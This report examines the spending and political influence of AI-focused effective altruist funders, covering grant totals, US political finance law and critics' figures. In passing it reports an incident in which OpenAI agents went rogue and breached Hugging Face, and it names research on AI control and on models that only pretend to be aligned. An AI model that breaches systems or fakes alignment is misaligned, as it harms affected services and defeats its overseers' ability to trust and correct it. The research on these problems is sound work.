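# The Spending and Political Influence of AI-Focused Effective Altruist Organisations: How Critics and Supporters Judge Them

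## Which organisations are meant, and what are they accused of?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money and time. It took shape among philosophers at Oxford in the late 2000s and first became known for malaria nets. During the 2010s, a growing part of the movement concluded that advanced artificial intelligence might be the world's most pressing problem. Its donors then paid for much of the early work on AI safety, research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. That money funded the growth of laboratories, think tanks, fellowship schemes and campaign groups. Critics used to call the money wasted, but many now complain that it bought too much political power.

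### From malaria nets to AI

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. The standard example of such a charity is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets. *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's main website, puts the average cost of saving a child's life with nets at about $5,500. Governments in rich countries typically spend more than $1 million to save one.

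Effective altruists usually choose among causes by asking how large a problem is, how much extra effort could reduce it, and how few people already work on it. Looking for neglected problems tends to lead to unusual subjects, according to the same introduction, and AI was a good fit. By its count, a few thousand researchers work on AI alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems further human values even once they match or surpass people, while hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, work on making AI more powerful.

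Longtermism further strengthened the cause. MacAskill's forum post *Longtermism* (2019) defines it as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that it is the key moral priority. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong view in a paper, and Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of that paper divides the view into a claim about what makes actions valuable and a claim about what people ought to do.

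A simple calculation shows why longtermism matters to a donor. If a trillion people may yet be born, and a research grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the grant protects a million future lives in expectation. Saving a million children with bed nets would cost $5.5 billion at $5,500 each, so on these numbers any grant below that price is the better buy. But nobody knows how to measure a grant's effect on the chance of extinction, and MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, a critical survey from 2022, found longtermist causes much harder to hold to account than nets. People can also worry about AI without accepting longtermism, because if human-level systems arrive within a decade, as many forecasters expect, the people at risk are alive now.

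Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience in 2014. People from the movement then helped start university centres and the alignment teams inside OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Many took jobs at these companies because, according to Nolan and Forlini, they believed AI could both benefit humanity and do great harm.

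The movement still works on causes other than AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, accepts that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. But in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Robinson calls it false to equate EA with AI safety and points out that global health still receives much more money. Olvera (2026), a supporter, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone.

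### What the organisations do

Most of the money comes through a few grantmakers. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Research institutes study AI systems and how they might fail. One of them, Redwood Research, investigated the incident in which OpenAI's rogue agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Redwood is funded by a Coefficient Giving grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley is older, and its early work helped to shape the movement's interest in AI. Its donors have included the Thiel Foundation and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, so even an institute close to the movement's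 origins has had money from outside Coefficient Giving.

Think tanks such as Forethought, which MacAskill co-founded, study how governments and societies should handle AI. Fellowship programmes pay people, often early in their careers, to work in AI policy or journalism. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places them in newsrooms. Open Philanthropy has funded both. Advocacy groups press for particular laws, and election committees buy advertisements for and against candidates.

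### What US law allows

An organisation's legal form determines how much political activity it may undertake and how much the public can learn about its donors. Three forms matter most.

| Legal form | Lobbying for laws | Campaigning for candidates | Publishing donors' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Limited; private foundations may do almost none | Forbidden | Only private foundations must |
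| 501(c)(4) "social welfare" group | Unlimited | Allowed, if it is not the group's main activity | Not required |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited spending, but no coordination with candidates | Required |

Donors to a 501(c)(3) can usually deduct the gift from their taxable income, which is one reason research institutes and fellowship programmes tend to take that form. A super PAC spends its money itself rather than giving it to candidates. In October 2026, for example, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that a super PAC favouring stricter AI rules would spend $1.2 million on online and streaming-television advertisements against three candidates for the House of Representatives.

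Organisers often pair a 501(c)(4) with a super PAC. The 501(c)(4) can collect money from donors it never names and pass it to the super PAC, whose public filing then lists the nonprofit as the source. Election spending whose original donors stay hidden in this way is called dark money. On the pro-safety side, for example, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), gave nearly $10 million to its affiliated super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC, in one reporting period.

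Hard money is money given directly to a candidate's campaign, and the amount is capped. In the 2026 elections, an individual can give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. According to Transformer's list of donations by OpenAI staff, several researchers gave one candidate the full $7,000 in two payments.

### Who counts as EA-linked?

Effective altruism has no leader and no official list of members. The movement's own introduction describes anyone who applies its principles to find better ways of helping others as "participating", a definition so broad that it includes people who have never heard of the movement. Counting only those who call themselves effective altruists would be too narrow, because it would leave out almost all the powerful people discussed in this report.

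A workable definition of an AI-focused EA organisation, for adding up money or assigning blame, is a body that works on AI risk or policy and draws most of its funding, founders or staff from the EA movement. Critics and reporters also link organisations to EA through their leaders' beliefs and personal connections, which are weaker ties.

A grant doesn't show that its recipient belongs to the effective altruism movement or is still allied with the funder, although funding looks like the firmest of these ties because grants leave records. Coefficient Giving became the largest funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2016 and, by Olvera's account, was the first big funder of the campaign to build more housing in American cities, but not every housing campaigner is an effective altruist. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure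 philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since become a leading donor to the political network that EA-linked groups oppose.

#### A grantee that rejects the label

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research, trains researchers and briefs policymakers. TIME credits it with the May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Open Philanthropy had given the Center $5,160,000 six months earlier, according to its grant record, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). The Center could spend this general support grant as it saw fit, so the money very probably helped to pay the people who organised the statement.

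Yet the Center's founder, Dan Hendrycks, has told reporters that he is not an effective altruist, and in September 2026 he published an essay in AI Frontiers, *Suicidal Compassion*, that harshly criticises the movement's role in AI. The essay argues that many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians with roots in EA, that their ethics gives a human no priority over a sentient machine, and that the public should therefore treat their influence as an "insider threat". *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on the movement's own forum, praised the essay as well informed.

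Some of Hendrycks's evidence is about jobs, such as the leading alignment posts that people from EA hold at OpenAI and DeepMind, and some is about personal ties, such as who shared a house in 2016 and who married whom. These personal ties are weak evidence of what anybody believes ten years later, and a multimillion-dollar grant is a stronger tie than having shared a house. Any total of EA money has to include CAIS, but it would be wrong to quote its director as a spokesman for EA opinion.

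#### Anthropic

Anthropic is hard to classify as an EA organisation. Scribner notes that TIME found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders, but that neither the chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor the president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. eNCA describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded both Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic.

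Anthropic therefore has real ties to effective altruism through early funders, staff and family, but its top leaders do not identify as effective altruists. The classification matters because Anthropic is a large company with its own customers, investors and political interests. If it counts as an EA organisation, its lobbying and political gifts belong in the movement's total and will far exceed much of the other spending. It is safer to count Anthropic separately and name the particular tie where it is relevant. Whether those ties create conflicts of interest is a matter of accountability and does not depend on what the Amodeis call themselves.

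#### A campaign group that AI workers pay for

Guardrails Alliance, the group behind the $1.2 million of advertisements, launched in June 2026 to support candidates who favour regulating AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance* that the group's founders, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, are Democratic operatives, and that its first money came from tech employees, labour unions and parents. The group campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety. According to Fearn (2026), seven OpenAI employees gave it more than $215,000.

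None of this makes it an EA organisation. Its founders come from another political tradition, and working for an AI company is not evidence that someone is an effective altruist. Transformer reports that $12.5 million of the $12.6 million donated by OpenAI staff was a single gift from Brockman to Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC on the other side. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company gives to no super PAC and that employees who donate speak for themselves. Brockman opposed Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who supported state AI laws. But Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that the company's other top donors sided with Anthropic's workers and gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him.

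Some doubt remains about who funds Guardrails Alliance, because it also has a 501(c)(4), which need not name its donors. This doubt also affects larger totals that include the group. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on the 2026 elections. The report includes Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's EA community, and Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million. Because of that group alone, as much as a quarter of the $48 million may not be "EA money".

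### What the critics allege

Critics make several accusations, not all of them compatible. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses EA-linked organisations of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for rules harmful to American competitiveness, and other officials adopted this argument in September 2026. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, alleges that Anthropic's allies are behind groups that present themselves as independent. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accuses the movement of giving a growing share of its money to other effective altruists, and the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch objects to reasoning that draws attention away from immediate harms and towards imagined catastrophes. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the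 AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies to restrain them.

Sacks and Williams can hardly both be right unless they mean different organisations, one a group lobbying for strict rules and the other a company building the technology, so the ties need to be named each time. Supporters often see the movement's prominence as to its credit. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended its New York conference in October 2026, told reporters that without EA's pioneers nobody would take AI risk very seriously today.

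Much of the quarrel comes from confusing two questions. The first is whether the money was well used, which depends on what the research and training produced and on what the same sum would have done if spent on bed nets. The second is whether the money bought influence, meaning the difference a group makes to the probability of a political outcome. Reach, meaning access to officials, reporters and voters, is much easier to show but proves less. For example, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent heavily to support Bores and its advertisements reached voters, but he lost the primary.

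Even clear evidence that these organisations influenced policy would not settle whether the change was good. That depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and on what the resulting rules do, so a person who thinks the danger is a hoax and a person who expects catastrophe will judge the same law in opposite ways. Accountability is a separate question, about who chose the goals, who could see where the money came from, and who could have stopped it. A voter might welcome an AI safety law and still object that a handful of donors had so much influence over its passage.

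## How much do these organisations spend, and on what?

Grantmakers with roots in effective altruism gave roughly half a billion dollars to AI safety and AI policy in 2025, about three quarters of it through Coefficient Giving. Most of the much larger figures cited in the political debate cover many years, include spending on malaria and farm animals, or count money that nobody has yet given away.

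### Coefficient Giving's AI grants

Coefficient Giving's public database lists 226 grants for 2025 in its AI fund and its fund for global catastrophic risks, worth about $400 million together. This total is only a rough measure of its AI spending, because the second fund may also pay for work on other dangers and Coefficient does not publish every grant. Many grants may be missing from the database. According to Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants that year, which would leave few for policy or training if the public list were complete.

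That team more than tripled its giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after it published a detailed call for research proposals. Technical research therefore made up about 40% of the $400 million. Nearly a quarter of the year's technical giving was a single grant to Redwood Research. It received $36,566,000 in November 2025 for work on controlling AI systems and on models that only pretend to be aligned, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

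The other $240 million, approximately, went to policy, security and training. Dividing it further requires judgement, because one grant often serves two purposes. A university centre for AI policy, for instance, produces papers and trains people who later work in government. The number of grants is also a poor guide to spending, because their sizes vary so much. Six neighbouring entries in Open Philanthropy's older grants list range from $18,548, for a dashboard on AI models' biological capabilities, to $5,423,018, for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, which received 86% of the six grants' total.

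Training and institution-building took a larger share before 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and helping new organisations start) at $168 million. If the CEO's letter, which gives a figure of $46 million for technical safety, defines that category the same way, the remaining $122 million, nearly three quarters, was for security and fieldbuilding. The $168 million does not seem to include policy grants.

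The two years together come to about $570 million. Coefficient has funded AI safety since 2015, so its total to the end of 2025 must be higher and could well approach $1 billion. Its early grants were often small. In 2019, for example, it gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS, now one of the main training programmes for safety researchers.

Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Half of that is for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, whose share Coefficient Giving raised from a planned $175 million to $1 billion in what it calls a one-off surge. That leaves at most $1 billion for AI, and the same money also has to cover farm animals, housing, biosecurity and scientific research. In March the chief executive, Alexander Berger,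 warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because staff were putting time into starting new organisations that could use more money later.

### The other funders

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on where to give. One of its staff said it directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice the 2024 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made 89 grants worth about $35 million. Tallinn has said that one public list of his giving omits about half of it, so his total giving is probably higher. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that bought shares in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, gave about $30 million, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

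Adding these funders to Coefficient's $400 million brings the 2025 total to about $525 million. Some double counting is hard to avoid because the funders also give to one another's projects. For example, Lightcone Commons, a fund that opened in 2026, gets money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and an older EA fund, so adding its grants to those of its backers counts the same dollars twice.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns for limits on advanced AI and also makes grants. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million. *Longtermist Funders*, from the reference site Longterm Wiki, lists only a little over $25 million in grants from FLI. FLI also spends money on its own campaigns, but it has clearly spent less than Buterin gave it.

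The well-known figure for the FTX Future Fund also does not measure spending. In October 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, planned to give away up to $1 billion by the end of the year. FTX and the fund collapsed the following month, when the fund's grants were still far below that sum.

Philanthropy may no longer be AI safety's largest source of money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum post built on a table of events and grants, concludes that government funding overtook it around 2023. That date may be wrong, because the data look patchy and include only about $1 million of grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, which include making society more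 resilient to AI. Its money belongs in a total for AI safety but not in one for EA, because the foundation did not grow out of effective altruism.

### Weiss-Blatt's $500 million

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has spent years mapping the organisations that warn of existential risk from AI. Her best-known figure is the roughly $500 million that she says effective altruists gave this "ecosystem". She later cited a second summary of public data that came to $883 million. She then noted, in a post on X reproduced in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, that neither sum included FLI's $665 million, and raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

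The addition is correct, but it mixes two kinds of number. The original totals mainly describe what donors gave to the field over several years. The increase is a single gift to one organisation, which had not passed most of it on as grants. The gift was a volatile asset, valued at around the time it arrived. Counting both FLI's income and its later grants to others would also count some money twice. The earlier totals are therefore a better measure of spending.

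The $500 million estimate of what EA-linked donors have put into the field is, if anything, out of date and too low, since the 2025 grants alone come to about as much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) similarly reports that "hundreds of millions of dollars" were spent over the past decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously.

Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that by November 2025 Weiss-Blatt's figure was more than $1 billion for efforts to "study or mitigate" the risk. David Sacks was by then calling it "propaganda money" and saying it had paid for a global publicity campaign. But the hundreds of entries on Weiss-Blatt's map include university laboratories, and testing whether a model obeys its instructions is not publicity. If technical research took 40% of the $500 million, as it did of Coefficient's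 published grants in 2025, communications would have shared the remaining $300 million or so with policy, training and security. The 40% may be too high for earlier years, when technical grants were smaller, so the remainder could be somewhat larger.

Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wants AI's benefits. That answers the charge of doom-mongering better than it answers Weiss-Blatt's other claim, that the movement is "top down". She bases that claim on how few donors fund the movement, and the figures confirm that funding is concentrated. One grantmaker supplies three quarters of the money, so its preferences will shape much of what gets done.

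### The Bull Moose Project's $6 billion

Buzzetti, president of the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, said in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* in 2026 that effective altruist groups backed by Anthropic had "already spent $6 billion totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The group's own summary of the report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, does not support that claim.

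The summary gives the sum as $5.9 billion "deployed". Two thirds of it, $3.9 billion, consists of grants by Coefficient Giving to all of its causes, including malaria nets, vaccine trials and the welfare of farmed chickens. Some of these causes may appeal more to the left than to the right, but buying malaria nets for Africa does not help the Democratic Party. On the estimates above, AI accounts for perhaps a quarter of the $3.9 billion at most. The $3.9 billion also understates Coefficient's total giving, which Smith puts at $7 billion so far. Correcting it would raise the headline number without making it a better measure of political spending.

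Of the $5.9 billion total, $2 billion is not Coefficient grants. According to the summary, $611 million of the total, about a tenth, is political giving, the only part that could plausibly count as support for Democrats. The remaining $1.4 billion or so is neither Coefficient grants nor political gifts.

The $611 million also shrinks if only donors with ties to EA are counted. The donors in the summary include LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, both major Democratic donors who are not known as effective altruists. Moskovitz gave $135 million, all of it to Democrats, according to the same summary. That is a very large sum for one person, and critics are right to treat him as a partisan donor, but it is 2.3% of $5.9 billion. Bankman-Fried's donations would add to this amount under any definition that includes donors the movement has since disowned. Even the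 $135 million overstates what Moskovitz spent on AI politics, because gifts to Democrats do not necessarily support AI regulation.

The claim that 99.8% of the money went to Democrats covers different donations in different accounts. The summary applies it to the whole $611 million, while Buzzetti's announcement applies it to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The New York Post, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, applied it only to money given to candidates, and said that the $611 million also covered dark money groups and AI safety organisations such as FLI. These accounts cannot all be right. If the Post's version is correct, some of the "political giving" consists of ordinary grants to nonprofits.

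Pixel Envy, a technology blog, also notes that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees. These ties are a reason to check the group's sums, but the sums are wrong regardless of who published them.

### How the total depends on the definition

The definition of EA-linked money gets broader with each row of this table. The first four rows cover a single year, and the last two use the Bull Moose Project's figures.

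| What counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's technical safety grants | 2025 | $157 million |
| All Coefficient's published grants on AI and catastrophic risks | 2025 | About $400 million |
| The same, plus Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic | 2025 | About $525 million |
| The same, plus Coefficient's giving to all other causes | 2025 | Over $1.1 billion |
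| All causes, political donations, and donors with ties to Anthropic | Several years | $5.9 billion |
| The same, plus money pledged but not yet given | Several years and the future | $43.7 billion |

The largest total is more than 270 times the smallest. The third row is the most useful for a dispute about AI policy, because it covers the grantmakers with clear ties to the movement and excludes their work on malaria. It still includes a good deal of spending unrelated to policy, such as a $70,000 entry in Open Philanthropy's list for improving a mathematics benchmark.

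### How much of it is lobbying?

Very little of the spending in the third row can be lobbying in the legal sense. US disclosure law defines lobbying as paid contact with officials about legislation, regulations and similar decisions, and preparation for that contact. Laboratory experiments, fellows' stipends and general reports on AI risk don't qualify, even if a report later persuades a senator.

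Tax law also limits how much charities can spend on lobbying. A 501(c)(3) charity that opts for the fixed spending test may spend at most $1 million a year, and it needs a budget of about $17 million to be allowed that much. If 20 charities of that size lobbied up to the limit, they would spend $20 million, or 4% of $525 million.

This estimate is weakest for the 501(c)(4) groups, which have no such cap. The biggest known gift to one of them came from a company, Anthropic (2026), which has given $40 million to Public First Action on the condition that the money pays for public education and policy work and not for influencing any candidate's election. Advertising that educates the public about AI is not registered lobbying either, although its purpose may be to change a law. The legal category is therefore narrow, and critics have a point when they say that it misses much of how money is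 used to influence politics.

AI companies' lobbying is easier to measure, because they file quarterly reports. In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, added up the filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. It found that the three spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

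Nobody appears to have published the comparable figure for all EA-linked groups, which would be their registered federal lobbying over the same nine months. About 18 large charities would each have to lobby up to their legal maximum for a year to equal what three companies spent in nine months. The industry's total is higher, because those three do not include Google, Microsoft, Meta or the trade associations. Not all of the industry's lobbying opposes regulation. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, and the $37 million includes Anthropic's lobbying.

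People on both sides compare the spending unfairly. Comparing $525 million of EA-linked grants with $18 million of corporate lobbying makes the safety groups look about 30 times richer, but the first figure includes research and the second covers only lobbying. Lobbying reports omit the $125 million that the industry-backed network Leading the Future raised in 2025 for its election work. On the other side, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is an exaggeration given Anthropic's $40 million.

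### The money that Anthropic's shareholders may give

The largest sums cited in the debate are pledges. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Bull Moose Project puts publicly committed money at $37.8 billion. Buzzetti rounds this up to $40 billion and attributes it to the founders.

If $37.8 billion is 80% of the seven founders' wealth, together they own $47.25 billion, or $6.75 billion each. At the $380 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in February 2026, that is a stake of about 1.8% per founder. Because the founders pledged a share of their wealth rather than a fixed amount, the total would rise to $75.6 billion if the company's value doubled and fall to $18.9 billion if it halved.

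Other estimates count different people. A model on the Longterm Wiki estimates that between $27 billion and $76 billion of EA-aligned money will come from Anthropic at the February valuation, after an allowance for risk. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism’s New Kingmakers* (2026), a critical article, predicts well over $100 billion, but counts shares in OpenAI as well as Anthropic. The highest figure, $370 billion, comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe and combines the wealth of Anthropic's founders and employees with that of the OpenAI Foundation. TNW reports that American charities would receive about $37 billion a year if the owners gave away 10% of it annually. Not all of this is EA money, since the OpenAI Foundation has no allegiance to EA and many employees will have interests of their own.

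Little of the pledged wealth is liquid, because founders and employees can sell few of their shares until the stock trades publicly. Even then, insiders usually have to wait some months. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026.

The amount already granted is smaller still. Macroscopic's $30 million a year is one of the few visible cases of giving by an early Anthropic investor, and some of that money may not come from its Anthropic shares. Anthropic's own gifts do not reduce what its founders have promised to give. Besides the $40 million for Public First Action, the company has committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place fellows inside nonprofits.

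If the founders' $37.8 billion became available and they gave away 10% a year, they would donate about $3.8 billion annually. If a quarter of that went to AI safety and policy, the field would gain about $950 million a year, and its EA-linked funding would be almost three times its 2025 level. Berger doubts that anyone can predict the real share, and told Smith that Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much it will receive because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

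Funders are already changing what they do because they expect this money. Coefficient explained its extra $825 million for global health partly by the donations it expects others to make later. The announcement *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites that decision and similarly argues that new AI organisations need small grants now to grow big enough to use large ones when the shares can be sold.

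## Why did critics call the spending wasteful, and what is the reply?

Between about 2012 and 2022, critics who called EA spending on AI wasteful mainly argued that the danger was too speculative, that the money would save more lives if spent on bed nets, and that much of it went to the movement's own members and their comforts. AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has refuted most of the first argument. It has changed the calculations behind the second without settling them, and it has no bearing on the third.

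### A danger too speculative to fund

Karnofsky, who later funded much of the field, made one of the most detailed early criticisms in May 2012, when he was co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Institute expected that someone would eventually build an AI far more intelligent than people, and that this AI would reshape the world to maximise some goal. It therefore wanted a theory of how to give such an AI a "Friendly" goal, meaning one reasonably in harmony with what humans want.

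Karnofsky thought this plan was dangerous. Even if 100 brilliant experts had checked a Friendly design and found no fault, he would still have put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody could test the theory before the world's safety depended on it. He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive anyone there. A very intelligent "tool" of this sort would leave decisions to people, whereas the Institute concentrated on "agents" that carry out their own plans. Finally, he thought it more than 90% likely that the whole idea of Friendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or nonsensical.

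The Institute itself also worried Karnofsky. It had few expert endorsements and few achievements an outsider could check. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky still called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund until better organisations came along.

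By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) summarises his reasons, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives them in full. In 2012 he had assumed that AI experts ignored the Institute because they knew of strong counterarguments. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met more people who worked on AI, and came to think that most of their colleagues were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious.

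The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 surprised Karnofsky most. The book made much the same case as the Institute, so he had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms compelling. No AI researcher he came across used his argument about tools. Technical progress also weakened that argument. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning produced systems whose workings were very hard to inspect.

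These are good reasons to think that the experts weren't holding back a refutation. They are weaker evidence that the danger was large or that grants could reduce it, and Karnofsky wrote that he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* suggests that his doubts did not last. By 2025, when he was working at Anthropic, he believed that humanity was handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible.

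The journalist Dylan Matthews brought the same doubts to a wider public. He attended the movement's conference at Google's campus in Mountain View on the weekend of 31 July 2015, a date given in NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He had thought of effective altruists as people who bought bed nets, but found that most of them wanted to talk about AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes his complaint that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that their subject was the way to save the world.

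*Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply on the movement's forum, pointed out that several of the movement's best-known organisations still worked mainly on global poverty. Just before the panel that alarmed Matthews, the audience had heard from a woman who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy. The reply fairly corrected his picture of the movement, but it did not settle whether the AI money was well spent.

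Matthews (2026) retracts his criticism in *The AI people have been right a lot*, calling it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He had made the same mistake as Karnofsky, taking the silence of mainstream institutions as evidence that there was nothing to worry about. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner as one of the people who did better. In 2024, Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but readers can check AI's progress for themselves.

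Still, someone who gave to the Institute in 2012 may well have been right about the danger but wasted the money on the wrong research. Karnofsky's preference for tools has held up poorly, since AI companies now compete to sell agents, but his prediction that the Institute's theory would prove irrelevant has held up better. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of data, and nobody writes down their goals as a formula, so work on choosing the right formula has had little direct use.

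### Bed nets against a one-in-a-million chance

Even a critic who accepts that AI is dangerous can argue that the money would save more lives elsewhere. The usual reply is a calculation of expected value, which multiplies the size of a benefit by its probability. If $100 million of grants lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and about 8 billion people are alive, the grants save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bed nets save a life for about $5,500, so they save more than twice as many lives per dollar. But if the same grants lower the chance by one in 100,000, they save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, which is more than four times as many per dollar as bed nets.

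| Fall in the chance of extinction for $100 million | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $125,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 440,000 | About 18,000 | $5,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $1,250 |

The break-even point is about one in 440,000. By the same arithmetic, the roughly $525 million that EA-linked funders gave in 2025 had to lower the risk by about one in 84,000 to do as much good as nets. Nobody can measure whether it did, because researchers can't rerun history without a grant to see whether humanity survives, the way they can compare malaria deaths in villages with and without nets. The verdict therefore depends on a guess about how much the grants lowered the risk, and sensible people's guesses can easily differ by a factor of ten.

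The guess depends on the size of the danger and the share of it that the money removes. Suppose that $100 million removes one ten-thousandth of the danger. If AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, the grants lower the risk by one in a million, at a cost of $12,500 per expected life saved. If the chance is 10%, the cost falls to $1,250. Recent AI progress is a good reason to raise one's estimate of the danger, because it is now much harder to believe that very capable systems are impossible or centuries away. Some people will raise their estimate enough to stop considering the spending wasteful.

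But progress can also shrink the share of the danger that a donor's money removes. Once companies and governments pay for safety research, another $100 million of philanthropy adds less. As early as 2015, the success of *Superintelligence* and a large gift from Elon Musk made Karnofsky wonder whether the field was still neglected. If the danger is ten times greater than a donor thought but each dollar removes a tenth as large a share of it, the cost per life is back at $12,500.

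Matthews worried in 2015 that the grants might even increase the danger. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* replied that it would be odd if every approach made things worse, including rallying researchers and politicians. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj makes a newer and more specific objection, arguing that people from the movement made the feared technology possible. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists by this account, helped invent a training method based on human feedback. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned raw language models into useful assistants. Others helped discover that models improve predictably with size, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.

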